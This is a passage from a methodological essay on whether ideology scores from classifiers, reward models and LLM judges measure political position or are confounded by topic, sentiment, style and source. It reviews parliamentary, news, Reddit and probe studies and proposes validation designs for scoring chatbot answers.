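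Part of this failure may be unavoidable. Convention largely determines which positions belong together, so examples about economic policy give a classifier little basis for identifying which diplomatic strategy is left-wing. But a score that works only on the issues in its training data cannot support a general claim about a chatbot's ideology. *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts* (2026) describes a similar problem in a classifier trained on German parliamentary text, which wrongly labeled a statement right-wing, possibly because parliament does not discuss such ideas.

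A complementary test keeps the subject fixed and reverses the position. Researchers have done this with preference reward models, using paired left-wing and right-wing statements. If an ideology reward model gives both statements in a pair nearly the same score, it is measuring their shared subject.

### How sentiment towards a topic affects ratings

Human raters and LLM judges can also react to how a text portrays a person or party. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, estimated this effect in 9,830 news articles from AllSides. Each article had four ratings of left, center or right, from AllSides's experts, GPT-4o-mini, a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on 2,000 expert-labelled articles, and Llama 3.3. Llama also estimated how positively or negatively each article portrayed its topics.

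The study used double machine learning. One model predicts an article's rating from the topics it contains, and another predicts its sentiment from the same information. The method then measures whether articles with more positive sentiment than predicted also have ratings further to the right or left than predicted. This holds the presence of topics constant, so the result concerns how an article portrays a topic rather than whether it mentions it.

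Chatterjee coded left as 0, center as 1 and right as 2, and analysed the 20 most common topics together. For six topics, sentiment towards the topic had a statistically significant effect in all four sets of ratings. The table gives the change in rating when that sentiment rises by one standard deviation.

| Topic | Experts | GPT-4o-mini | Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
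| Donald Trump | +0.043 | +0.086 | +0.045 | +0.106 |
| Republican Party | +0.037 | +0.046 | +0.028 | +0.050 |
| Healthcare | −0.029 | −0.032 | −0.031 | −0.042 |
| Barack Obama | −0.038 | −0.049 | −0.038 | −0.057 |
| Hillary Clinton | −0.044 | −0.060 | −0.048 | −0.063 |
| Democratic Party | −0.046 | −0.054 | −0.047 | −0.051 |

Humans and language models agreed on the direction of every effect in the table. The effects were small. The largest, for Trump in Llama's ratings, was about a tenth of the distance from center to right. The four most common topics were Trump, elections, politics and presidential elections, and the last three had no significant effect in any set of ratings.

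The models' effects differed from the experts' mainly in size. Chatterjee reports that the two models without fine-tuning inflated the effects two- to threefold, but the table supports this only for Trump, where their effects were 2.0 and 2.5 times the experts'. For the other five topics, they were 1.1 to 1.5 times the experts'. More positive sentiment towards Joe Biden significantly shifted all three models' ratings to the left, but not the experts'. Sentiment about the White House and sentiment about defence each had a significant effect only on Llama's ratings.

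The word "cause" in the title depends on strong assumptions. The analysis did not control for outlet, so if right-wing outlets praise Trump and raters recognise those outlets, part of the apparent effect of praise could come from the outlets' reputations. No human checked Llama's sentiment estimates. Llama's own ratings may also correlate unusually strongly with these estimates because the same model produced both, although Chatterjee ran the two tasks in separate sessions.

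The result for Trump matters most for anyone who uses an unadapted language model as a judge. If a conservative criticises him, the criticism would tend to move the model's rating to the left by about twice as much as an expert's, even if that person holds conservative views on every policy.

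## Style: when a score reflects how a text is written

Two posts about gun laws can make the same argument in different styles, one long and formal, the other short and full of insults. If hostile posts are more common in the right-wing half of the training data, a reward model can use hostility to predict which forum a post came from, even if the developer matched the posts by topic. A change of government in Canada gave researchers an unusually good chance to test for this kind of confound.

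### Attack and defence in the Canadian parliament

Hirst, Riabinin and colleagues (2010), in *Text to Ideology or Text to Party Status?*, studied speeches from the 36th Canadian Parliament (1997–2000), when the Liberals governed and two conservative parties were in opposition. They combined each member's speeches into one document and counted its words, ignoring their order. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to separate liberals from conservatives. No member appeared in both the training and test data.

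In the English text of question period, when members question ministers, the classifier was 96.9% accurate. But the words most useful to it suggested that it had learned who was asking the questions. "Why" indicated a conservative, while "hon" and "member" indicated a liberal, because ministers address a questioner as "the hon. member". When the researchers removed the most common words, the words indicating a liberal included "congratulate" and "excellent", and those indicating a conservative included "resign" and "mismanage". Some words reflected policy interests, such as "housing" for liberals and "taxpayer" for conservatives.

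By the 39th Parliament (2006 to 2008), the Conservatives governed and the Liberals were in opposition. Hirst and colleagues trained a classifier on each parliament and tested each classifier on both. The table shows accuracy on the English text.

| Trained on | Tested on | Question period | Debates | Always guessing the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36th | 36th | 96.9% | 83.3% | 65.5% |
| 39th | 39th | 88.3% | 72.3% | 55.8% |
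| 36th | 39th | 43.3% | 44.6% | 55.8% |
| 39th | 36th | 34.5% | 36.2% | 65.5% |

The classifiers failed on the other parliament. They did about as well as if they had given every member the label that was more common in their training data, which would have been right for 44.2% of members in the first transfer and 34.5% in the second. These accuracies alone do not show that the classifiers had learned to tell attack from defence, because a classifier that had learned only that distinction would have mislabelled nearly everyone after the parties changed places. The results show that the classifiers had learned little about ideology that carried over, but new issues and vocabulary could also have contributed to the failure.

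Other results point more directly to attack and defence. Four of the ten words most typical of liberals in question period in the 36th Parliament were among the ten most typical of conservatives in the 39th. Emotion words also switched between the parties, with positive words typical of whichever party governed. A classifier using only the rates of positive and negative emotion words identified members' parties in question period with 80.5% accuracy in the 36th Parliament and 73.1% in the 39th, compared with 60.5% and 56.8% for guessing the larger group.

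Hirst and colleagues also added the left-wing opposition parties to the conservative ones in the 36th Parliament, which made the opposition ideologically mixed. The classifier's accuracy at separating the opposition from the Liberals in question period fell only from 96.9% to 95.6%. It should have fallen much further if the classifier relied on ideology.

A developer could try to remove the confound by training on periods when each side was in government. The Canadian evidence that this works is mixed. When the training data included both parliaments, accuracy in question period was 81.7% for members who sat in only one of them, compared with 51.9% for guessing the larger group. For members who sat in both, accuracy was 66.9%, compared with 64.0% for guessing the larger group.

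As in parliament, what people write in Reddit's partisan forums depends on who holds power. If all the training comments date from a Democratic presidency, criticism of the government will probably be more common in r/Conservative than in r/democrats. A model could learn to score such criticism as right-wing, even when it comes from the left and is aimed at a Republican president.

### Parliaments with other arrangements

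The European Parliament has no government and opposition in the Canadian sense. Hirst (2013) reports in *Finding positions in parliamentary text* that a similar classifier separated the Parliament's left-wing and right-wing members with 60% to 77% accuracy, depending on how much text each document contained. It identified a member's party among the five largest with 59% accuracy, compared with a baseline of 39%.

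The most useful words were more ideological than in Canada. They included "wages" and "privatisation" for the far left and "competitiveness" and "taxes" for the centre-right, but also party names, congratulations from the centre-left and words of censure from the liberals. Removing the contest between government and opposition therefore seems to have made the classification more ideological, although this evidence comes from comparing word lists from different parliaments. The classification still may not reflect a left-right scale, because Proksch and Slapin found that views on European integration also had an influence in the same parliament.

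Word use may also reflect ideology more in the US Congress than in Canada. *Language and Ideology in Congress* (2011) reports that word use predicted senators' ideological positions with 92% accuracy. Hirst and colleagues suggest that weaker party discipline and the separation of Congress from the executive might explain the difference. They also criticise an earlier version of the study, in which 44 of the 50 most ideologically extreme senators in the test data had appeared in the training data, so the classifier could have recognised their personal speaking styles. Its accuracy on moderate senators was as low as 52%.

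BERT, a newer type of text model, does not avoid the problem. Sulollari, Karan and Roth (2026), in *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations*, trained it on speeches from 1996 to 2018. By averaging its predictions over each member's speeches, they correctly identified the party of 88.6% of members. They found that parties that governed together came to sound more alike, while opposition parties moved away from them.

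Ideology still influenced the predictions. When the model misclassified members, it usually assigned them to politically similar parties. Members who changed party typically changed how they spoke only afterwards, which suggests that language partly follows membership. But most of them joined new parties, which had little established style to adopt beforehand.

Researchers could now repeat the Canadian test in many more parliaments. *Multilingual Power and Ideology Identification in the Parliament* (2024) provides speeches from 29 national and regional parliaments, labelled by political orientation and by membership of the governing coalition. Researchers could use a modern reward model instead of word counts, training it on speeches from periods of left-wing government and testing it on speeches from periods of right-wing government.

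### A shared style at both extremes

Style can also show how partisan a text is without showing which side it supports. *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues, 2017) analysed 1,627 articles from nine publishers, collected over seven weekdays shortly before the 2016 US election. Three publishers were mainstream, three were hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) on the left and three on the right.

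They trained one classifier on style features, such as short sequences of letters and parts of speech, readability scores, paragraph length and the amount of quotation. A second used word counts to measure topic, although word counts also reflect position. The test articles all came from publishers outside the training data, so neither classifier could succeed by recognising a publisher.

| Task | Style | Topic | Always guessing mainstream |
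|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan or mainstream | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Left, right or mainstream | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

Style was the better predictor of whether an article was hyperpartisan, but the worse predictor when the classifier also had to identify the side. The classifier labelled 66% of the misclassified left-wing articles "right-wing", compared with about 40% if errors had been proportional to the sizes of the other two groups. It labelled 40% of the misclassified right-wing articles "left-wing", compared with an expected 24%.

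Potthast and colleagues then left one side out of training. A style classifier trained only on right-wing and mainstream articles labelled 74% of left-wing articles as hyperpartisan, compared with 34% of mainstream ones. One trained only on left-wing and mainstream articles labelled 66% of right-wing articles as hyperpartisan, compared with 26% of mainstream ones.

They also used unmasking, a method that repeatedly removes the features that best separate two groups and measures how quickly the remaining differences disappear. The differences between left and right disappeared faster than those between either side and the mainstream.

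Potthast and colleagues conclude that extremists share a common style. A narrower explanation is that these six publishers shared a format suited to Facebook, where the researchers found their posts. Their articles averaged about 400 words, compared with 692 for the mainstream articles. Nine publishers are too few to separate the effects of extremism from those of format.

Either way, the result is a reason for caution about scores that compare one side with the centre. A model trained to separate a heated right-wing forum from a calm centrist one could give a high score to a heated left-wing post. Nakamura and colleagues' separate Left and Right models could both give high scores to an angry answer if the partisan texts in their training comparisons were angrier than the centrist ones. Comparing left-wing and right-wing texts directly should reduce this problem, because hostility common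 to both sides would mostly cancel out.

Tone also helps little in distinguishing left from right. Chatterjee and Bauer further trained a text model to predict how positive or negative news articles were. Its F1 score for the ideology of tweets rose from 0.501 to 0.511 on familiar issues and fell from 0.281 to 0.279 on unfamiliar ones, and neither change was distinguishable from zero.

With training on both tone and news themes, the model missed 36.9% of the sentences with biased wording in *The New York Times*, down from 52.7%. But the same training made it more likely to mistake opposition to a named target for support, with the error rate rising from 12.8% to 15.2%. Tone may therefore help a model notice loaded language without helping it tell which side the language supports.

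### When style is part of ideology

Removing every difference in style would be a mistake, because some word choices express the speaker's position. Hirst (2014) gives an example from the US Congress, where liberals preferred the word "gay" and conservatives preferred "homosexual". The words refer to the same people, but many readers hear a different attitude in each.

Ideology may cause other stylistic differences. Cichocka and colleagues (2016) found that conservatives favour noun-based constructions, such as "she is an idealist" instead of "she is idealistic". One proposed explanation is that nouns make categories seem more definite, which appeals to people with a strong need for order and certainty.

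Even if that explanation is correct, it mainly justifies a guess about the author's politics, as the word "Rivian" does in a comment about cars. Rewriting an argument for higher taxes with more nouns does not make the argument more conservative.

Style can also be linked to ideology only by accident, as when one forum's rules encourage detailed explanations. A researcher can test whether a feature helps express a position by changing only that feature and asking readers from both sides what position the text takes. If their answers change, readers treat the feature as part of the position. The question should not be about who wrote the text, because readers may have learned that conservatives use more nouns without thinking that nouns make a text more conservative.

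Separating a lasting effect of ideology from a local habit requires a different test, such as following the same people as they change forums or as their party gains or loses power. The Canadian parties' language of attack and defence fails this test. The moralised language of right-wing Reddit users partly fails it too, since Mamakos and colleagues found that it was weaker in politically mixed forums. A preference for nouns would pass if conservatives showed it across languages, platforms and changes of government.

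### Can neutral conversations pass on opinions?

If style and ideology are linked, a chatbot might pick up its raters' opinions from their preferences about apolitical answers. A small experiment tested a version of this idea, using raters' countries instead of their ideologies. For each of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico), the researchers selected about 600 pairs of higher-rated and lower-rated answers from neutral conversations in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers.

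They then trained four copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, one for each country, with direct preference optimization. This method makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answers without training a separate reward model. The experiment therefore tests what a chatbot can learn from preference data and provides no direct evidence about ideology reward models.

The researchers compared the four models' answers to international survey questions with those of people in each country. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the American and British models' answers were closer to those of their own country than to those of the others, by 0.022 and 0.021. The Chilean and Mexican models' answers were further from those of their own country than from those of the others, by 0.033 and 0.016. None of these differences was distinguishable from zero.

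The models had barely acquired different styles either. Only 3 of 22 style features differed reliably between the American and British models. A classifier could tell their outputs apart with 52.7% accuracy, while always guessing "American" would have scored 51.7%.

This is weak evidence against transfer. If training hardly changed the models' styles, the experiment could not show whether opinions transfer along with style. A larger model or more training data might have given a different result. People in the same country also disagree about politics, so their preferences may have had no common political lean. Grouping raters by ideology would be a more relevant test.

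### Removing style from a score

The simplest remedy is to rewrite every text in one register. A developer asks a language model to put all the training texts into plain prose of similar length while keeping their positions, then trains the reward model on the results with the original forum labels. New texts need to be rewritten the same way before scoring. The rewriter may also remove meaningful choices, for example by replacing "homosexual" with "gay" or by taking a sarcastic remark literally. People should therefore compare a sample of texts before and after rewriting to see whether the positions have changed.

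The other methods leave the text alone and change the model's internal representation of it, a list of numbers from which the model computes the score. Adversarial removal trains two parts of a model against each other:

1. An encoder turns each text into a representation, from which one classifier predicts the forum.
2. A second classifier, the adversary, tries to predict a style label, such as "hostile" or "calm", from the same representation.
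3. Training adjusts the encoder to help the first classifier and hinder the adversary.

The encoder's objective is to minimise

forum error − λ × style error

where λ sets how much weight the developer gives to removing style. An adversary that performs no better than chance may simply be too weak, so the developer should train a new classifier afterwards to check whether the style information is still there.

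Nullspace projection removes style with geometry. The developer trains a linear classifier to predict the style label and finds the direction w (scaled to length 1) that it relies on. Each representation x then becomes

x′ = x − (w · x) w

which removes everything along that direction. The developer repeats this until no linear classifier can predict the style label better than chance. A non-linear model might still recover it.

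Both methods can remove ideology along with style if the two are correlated in the training data. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, position (higher is further right) and hostility. Because hostile texts in the data also tend to be right-wing, the style classifier finds the direction w = (0.6, 0.8). Projection leaves only the combination

0.8 × position − 0.6 × hostility

A right-wing text with a position of 1 now scores 0.8 if its hostility is 0, but 0.2 if its hostility is 1. The correction has made calm writing look right-wing. To avoid this, the developer could train the style classifier on data with equal shares of left-wing and right-wing texts at each level of hostility.

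### Subtracting a neutral version

Li and colleagues propose a method that deals with topic and style together, as one option for designing a measure under their Construct Validity Protocol. A language model rewrites the text to remove its position but keep everything else. The measure is then

score(text) − score(neutralized text)

Subtracting the score of a text's neutral rewrite from the score of the text cancels the contributions of topic and style, if the rewrite keeps both the same. It also cancels the arbitrary constant in a pairwise reward model's score, so a result of zero means that the text scores the same as its neutral version.

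Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a text's scores for topic, hostility and position. A hostile post in favour of gun control gets +1.4 for topic, because the right-wing forum discusses guns more, +0.8 for hostility and −1.5 for position. The total is +0.7, so the post looks right-wing. The table shows what happens with three different rewriters.

| What the rewriter does | Score of the rewrite | Original minus rewrite |
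|---|---|---|
| Removes only the position | 1.4 + 0.8 = 2.2 | −1.5 |
| Also makes the style calm and formal (−0.2) | 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2 | −0.5 |
| Keeps the style but adds a left-wing lean (−0.4) | 1.4 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.8 | −1.1 |

Only the first rewriter recovers the post's position. The second kind of rewriter is a likely failure because language models often tidy up the prose they rewrite. The score after subtraction then still includes the difference in tone between the hostile original and the calm rewrite. Instructions for neutral rewriting therefore have to require removing the opinion but keeping the insults and slang, which may be impossible when an insult expresses the opinion.

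The third rewriter's "neutral" version leans left by 0.4, so the original looks 0.4 further right than it should. If the lean were the same for every text, comparisons between texts would still be correct, but an audit would have the wrong neutral point. A gun-law explainer that takes no position would score +0.4 instead of 0. Comparisons between texts would also be wrong if the lean varied by topic, or if the rewriter removed conservative opinions more thoroughly than liberal ones.

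Evidence from summarisation suggests that a language model used to rewrite texts neutrally could introduce political bias. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites a study by Vijay and colleagues in which language models' summaries of polarising news consistently favoured the Democrats. Summarising differs from neutral rewriting, and newer models may behave differently, but a developer cannot assume that a rewriter is neutral.

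Li and colleagues do not use neutral rewriting in their worked example on gratitude, so its accuracy for ideology is unknown. A developer could check it with texts that people on both sides judge to take no position. After subtraction, the average score of these texts should be close to zero on every topic. A developer could also score pairs of texts that take opposite positions in the same style. The two scores in each pair should be about equally far from zero. Repeating the procedure with a language model from another developer could reveal a lean specific to one rewriter, but not a lean that both share.

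## Whether the score keeps its meaning on text from a new source

Transfer is a score's ability to keep its meaning on texts from a source outside its training data. A developer who trains a reward model on Reddit comments and then uses it to score a chatbot's answers depends on transfer. Transfer succeeds if the score has measurement invariance, which means that texts with the same ideology get the same score on average, whatever their source.

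### Lost accuracy and a shifted zero

Suppose that a text's score depends on its position like this:

score = a + b × position + noise

Here a is the average score of a text in the political middle, and b is how much the score changes with political position. Invariance requires a and b to be the same for every source. If b is smaller on a new source, the score distinguishes left from right less accurately. If a is different, texts from that source tend to look further left or right than they are.

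In the example below, half of the texts are left-wing (position −1) and half are right-wing (+1). The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and a user reads any score below 0 as left.

| Source | Chance that a right-wing text outscores a left-wing one | Share of texts read as left |
|---|---|---|
| Forum comments (a = 0, b = 1) | 92% | 50% |
| Chatbot answers, weaker response (a = 0, b = 0.2) | 61% | 50% |
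| Chatbot answers, shifted zero (a = −0.8, b = 1) | 92% | 69% |

The chatbot in the last row is perfectly balanced, but an audit would report that it leans left. The first column doesn't reveal the problem because it, like rank correlations, depends only on the order of the scores. Accuracy and F1 scores usually fall in both cases, so they don't show which failure occurred. Pairwise reward models are especially vulnerable to a shift because their zero point is arbitrary, and a zero point that suits forum comments may not suit other text.

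Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, separated poor threshold placement from poor ranking in classifiers that detect fake news, a different task with similar source-label problems. A simple word-based classifier's F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.81 when the test articles came from different subject categories than the training articles. Most of the fall came from a poorly placed threshold and a different share of fake articles in the test set. Restoring the original share raised the F1 score to 0.94. A measure of ranking ability fell by only 5 points, but on a separate collection of political claims, the ranking was close to chance.

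LLM judges of political lean seem to rate articles as further left than they are. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models also recognised 19.2% of "Far Left" articles but only 2.0% of "Far Right" ones, which is consistent with a general shift to the left.

### From Congress to news sites and wikis

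In *The Perils of Classifying Political Orientation From Text*, Yan, Lavoie and Das (2017) gave an early and stark demonstration of poor transfer. They assembled three American collections, each half liberal and half conservative: speeches by Democrats and Republicans in Congress, articles from the websites Salon and Townhall, and pages from the partisan encyclopedias RationalWiki and Conservapedia. They trained a classifier on each collection, using counts of word pairs, and tested it on all three. The table gives the probability that the classifier ranked a random conservative text and a random liberal text in the right order, where chance is 0.50. Training and test texts came from the same year.

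| Trained on | Tested on Congress | Tested on news sites | Tested on wikis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| News sites | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Wikis | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The classifiers had lost most of their ability to tell the sides apart. A shift in the score's zero point cannot explain these results, because it does not affect the measure. A method designed to adapt a classifier to new sources raised the best transfer result, from Congress to news sites, only to 0.69. That pair may have done best because political phrases spread between the two. New three-word phrases typically appeared in Congress about two days before the news sites.

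Yan and colleagues also used the three classifiers to rank the 500 most active Wikipedia administrators by the political lean of their edits. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.01. The administrator whom the Congress classifier ranked most liberal was 487th on the wiki classifier's list. One of the rankings could still be right, and if administrators edit neutrally, there may have been little ideology to find. But a researcher using only one of the classifiers would have had a complete ranking and no sign that it might be meaningless.

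Yan and colleagues argue that the labels stand for different concepts, so being from Townhall instead of Salon is not the same as being a Republican instead of a Democrat. They support this with an experiment that added congressional speeches to the training data for the news sites. Once the training data included at least 10% of the news articles, adding the speeches made the classifier worse at sorting the rest.

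That result could also arise if topic and wording differ between Congress and news sites but position means the same in both. The much larger collection of speeches could then lead a simple classifier to rely on the wrong words. Either way, a developer cannot assume that a label such as "right" keeps its meaning from one source to the next.

Scores can also become less accurate on text written later than the training data. A classifier trained on Salon and Townhall articles from 2006 reached 0.87 on articles from 2007 and did progressively worse on later years. A reward model trained on old Reddit comments could have the same problem with a current chatbot's outputs.

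A classifier can also fail to transfer between groups of users on the same platform. Cohen and Ruths, in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, found that published accuracies were nearly 30% higher than researchers could expect for general Twitter users. Earlier studies had tested their classifiers mainly on politicians and politically vocal users, whose posts are easier to classify.

### Training on one dataset or on many

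These studies used older methods, so better text models might have solved the problem. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, tested this with 12 American datasets, which included news articles, politicians' tweets, podcast descriptions, party platforms and statements written by GPT-4. They trained models in two ways. In the first, a model learned from a single dataset and was tested on that dataset and on the others. In the second, it learned from all but one of ten datasets and was tested on the one left out. (They dropped two datasets from this test because many of their articles also appeared elsewhere.)

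The table gives average F1 scores. POLITICS is the text model that Liu and colleagues trained on news coverage of the same stories. Guessing would score about 0.33 with three labels (left, center and right) and 0.50 with two.

| Training data | Text model | Familiar datasets | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset, three labels | BERT | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| One dataset, three labels | POLITICS | 0.81 | 0.46 |
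| One dataset, two labels | BERT | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| One dataset, two labels | POLITICS | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| All but one | BERT | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| All but one | POLITICS | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| All but one, more examples and tuning | POLITICS | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| All but one, more examples and tuning | DeBERTa large | 0.75 | 0.66 |

BERT models trained on one dataset performed close to chance on the others. Training on more varied data helped, as did using POLITICS, a model already trained on political news. But the best models still scored much lower on unseen datasets than on those they were trained on.

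The results for left-out datasets are probably somewhat optimistic. Volf and Simko kept the version of each model that performed best on other examples from the left-out dataset, which a developer facing a new source could not do. In addition, five of the ten datasets consist of news with AllSides labels, so a left-out news dataset probably shared outlets with the training data.

The scores behind these averages vary widely. The larger DeBERTa model scored 0.96 on one left-out set of GPT-4 statements, which has two labels and about 62 words per statement, and 0.46 on another, which has three labels and about 11 words per statement. The high score shows that a model trained on human writing can sometimes classify machine-written opinions very well. But GPT-4 wrote these statements to express a given ideology, and most chatbot answers are much less explicit.

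More powerful text models do not reliably solve this problem. Among models trained on a single three-label dataset, DeBERTa scored 0.39 on unseen data, barely above the older BERT's 0.38. In Verma's fake-news experiment, a neural model beat the simple classifier on familiar subjects but lost two and a half times as much ranking ability on new ones. A more capable model can also be better at exploiting differences between the training sources.

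### What an outlet label says about an article

Many of the news datasets give each article the political label of its outlet. Volf and Simko had treated every article in one of them, a sample of 100,000 articles from the web archive CommonCrawl, as political. The best available classifier for detecting political texts classified only 33% of them as political. Volf and Simko inspected the articles it had marked as non-political and confirmed that most were non-political.

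In such a dataset, a match report from a conservative outlet is labeled as right-wing writing. The article expresses no ideology, so a model can learn its label only from other features, such as the outlet's choice of subjects or its house style. Volf and Simko removed the articles that the classifier most confidently marked as non-political. But their filter tests only whether the main topic is politics, so a neutral explainer of an election law would keep its outlet's label.

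Baly and colleagues found that only 3.1% of articles had a label different from their outlet's. This finding has been cited to defend outlet labels, but it cannot justify giving an outlet's label to everything the outlet publishes. The articles were ones that AllSides had selected to show how different sides covered political topics, and "center" in that dataset means a centrist position, not an absence of politics.

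Even in this carefully selected collection, BERT's accuracy was 43 points lower on unseen outlets. Baly and colleagues tried two ways to stop BERT from relying on the outlet. One was adversarial training, used here to remove information about the outlet instead of style. The other was triplet loss, which retrains BERT to bring together articles with the same leaning from different outlets.

| Version of BERT | Accuracy on unseen outlets |
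|---|---|
| No correction | 36.8% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% |
| Triplet loss | 51.4% |
| Always guessing the most common label | 41.7% |

Adversarial training recovered 22% of the lost accuracy, and triplet loss recovered 34%. Each figure comes from a single training run tested on 12 outlets, so the exact values are uncertain.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the corrected model had learned something about the articles themselves. Adding the uncorrected BERT's representation of the article to the biographies of the outlet's Twitter followers raised accuracy only from 62.7% to 63.1%, but adding the representation from the version trained with triplet loss raised it to 72.0%. The articles therefore contained information that carried over to new outlets but that ordinary training did not capture.

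Both corrections need several sources on each side. If a developer uses one forum for the left and one for the right, the forum determines the label. A classifier that cannot identify the forum then cannot identify the side either, and any two texts with the same leaning come from the same forum. Nakamura and colleagues' Left, Center and Right models have this limitation because each uses one subreddit.

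### Errors that longer texts do not fix

Shorter texts contain fewer clues, so a classifier can do worse on a new source even if what it learned still applies there. In *Automating Political Bias Prediction*, Biessmann (2016) trained a classifier to identify German parties from speeches in parliament. Its F1 score was 0.62 on other speeches and 0.30 on single sentences from party manifestos. Much of the drop was due to length, since the classifier identified some parties almost perfectly when Biessmann joined the sentences on each broad topic into longer texts.

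The remaining errors were systematic. A classifier trained on speeches from the next parliament assigned every topic in the Green Party's manifesto to one of the governing parties. Biessmann suggests that the government had adopted Green policies, such as support for renewable energy. Another possibility is that manifestos resemble a governing party's speeches because they propose policies instead of attacking opponents. In either case, more text made the classifier more consistent but not correct. Averaging thousands of chatbot answers would likewise not correct a shift in the score's zero point.

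*Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts*, a newer study, found a similar effect of length when it tested its three best classifiers on tweets by members of the German parliament. Accuracy rose steadily with length and was only 50 to 65% for shorter tweets. The models also ranked differently on articles from 33 news outlets than on familiar texts, so the model that does best on held-out data may not be the best choice for a new source.

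### Internal probes that carried over

The most encouraging results come from linear probes, which predict ideology from a language model's internal activations. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) tested them in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*. They prompted three small chatbots to write a statement as each of 552 American politicians, nearly all members of Congress, and recorded the activations of the models' attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. They then used each head's activations to fit a linear formula that predicts the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, a left-right position calculated from votes.

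The average prediction of the 32 best heads had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.89, depending on the chatbot, with the voting scores of politicians left out of the fitting. Kim and colleagues then prompted the chatbots to report as each of 400 news outlets. Without retraining, the same probes ranked the outlets much as human analysts had, with correlations of 0.80, 0.76 and 0.72.

This result is notable because the probes had been fitted only to politicians, but it does not show that a score fitted to one kind of writing works on another. The prompt contained the outlet's name but no articles, and Kim and colleagues applied the probes before the chatbot had written anything. The experiment shows that these chatbots represent politicians and outlets along a similar left-right direction, which they could have learned from what people say about both. Rank correlations also cannot be used to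 tell whether the outlets as a group had shifted to the left or right.

Some of the other results raise the possibility that the zero point shifts on text from a new source. When the chatbots wrote essays on nine political issues, the probes scored all three slightly to the right of zero on average. In a separate test, GPT-4o rated the chatbots' statements on the same issues as leaning liberal on average. The first test used prompts for essays and overviews, while the second had the chatbots complete a sentence that began with "I believe". Because the prompts differed, the disagreement does not prove a shift, but zero on a scale based on congressional votes may not be neutral for an essay.

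*Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a University of Chicago master's thesis (Zhang, 2026), tested whether shifting a model's activations along the direction fitted by this kind of probe also affects other tasks. Zhang shifted three chatbots' activations to the left or right while they judged whether 240 political statements were liberal or conservative. Pushing Llama 2 to the left consistently made it call more statements conservative, whether Zhang changed 8 attention heads or 96. With Llama 3.1, the effect was reversed in four of five settings.

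Simulated votes hardly followed the direction. Chatbots told to answer as liberals chose Joe Biden over Donald Trump no matter how Zhang pushed them. Llama 2, told to answer as a conservative, became more likely to choose Biden when Zhang pushed it to the right.

In a model that accepts both text and images, the probe's scores for official portraits of members of Congress also correlated at 0.54 with the members' voting scores, but the model may simply have recognised the politicians. Zhang acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate ideology from cues about particular politicians, and proposes fitting a probe to party manifestos instead. The thesis suggests that a direction can be related to ideology in several tasks without having the same effect in each.

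### Why chatbot answers are a hard target

Chatbot answers differ from forum comments more than the news sources in these studies differ from one another. Most chatbot answers are polite, grammatical and organised, and the user usually chooses the topic. Few comments in a partisan forum look like this, so the training data do little to determine how a reward model scores chatbot answers.

Suppose prose in a chatbot's style makes up 1 in 10 million comments in a left-wing forum and 3 in 10 million in a right-wing one. The ideal pairwise score would then move every answer in that style to the right by log 3, or about 1.1 points. A training set of a million comments would probably contain no examples, so the actual model would have to extrapolate from other features, such as formality. For example, a model that had learned from r/libertarian to treat formal writing as libertarian could make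 a chatbot look libertarian on every subject. Held-out accuracy would not reveal this mistake, because the held-out comments would contain almost no prose in a chatbot's style either.

Chatbots also often present both sides. In an essay on abortion that Kim and colleagues reproduce, the chatbot Mistral first described each side's arguments and the role of the courts, then called the right to choose "a fundamental human right". A score averaged over the whole essay would understate this position, and a model that reads only the beginning could miss it. Volf and Simko cut off texts after 256 tokens (roughly 256 words), reasoning that the political leaning of most of their texts is clear from the start. That was reasonable for their datasets, but a long chatbot answer may take a position only in its last paragraph.

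Hedges can have a similar effect. In the same study, Llama 2's statement on immigration described the issue as complex and acknowledged concerns about border security, but supported a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. Someone coding policy positions would record that support, but a reward model might respond more to the cautious language around it, particularly if such language is more common in one forum than in the other.

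Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that chatbots instructed to be neutral expressed more ambivalence, and that users saw their answers as more neutral (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *New data on the political slant of AI models*, 2025). An answer could become more ambivalent while still favouring the same policy, so a validation study would need to record ambivalence and policy position separately.

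A reward model also scores refusals, even though an answer that declines to discuss abortion takes no position on it. If a chatbot refuses more often on some topics than on others, the scores for those refusals will affect its average. Researchers would need to identify refusals before interpreting the remaining scores.

### The missing validation set

To test the fourth premise, researchers need chatbot answers on many topics and in several registers. Each topic should have answers that argue for the left, answers that argue for the right, answers that present both sides, and refusals. It should also have forum comments that take the same positions, so researchers can compare the two kinds of text. Human coders from both the left and the right should judge which policies each text supports, without knowing its source.

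For the texts that take a position, researchers could then fit

score = a + b × position + c × chatbot + d × position × chatbot + topic + noise

where "chatbot" is 1 for a chatbot answer and 0 for a forum comment. The value of c is the shift in the zero point, and d is the change in how strongly the score responds to position. Invariance requires both to be close to zero. With 400 matched pairs of comments and answers, balanced between left and right, and a standard deviation of 1 point in the difference between their scores, the standard error of c would be about 0.05 points. That would be precise enough to detect the shift of 0.8 in the earlier example.

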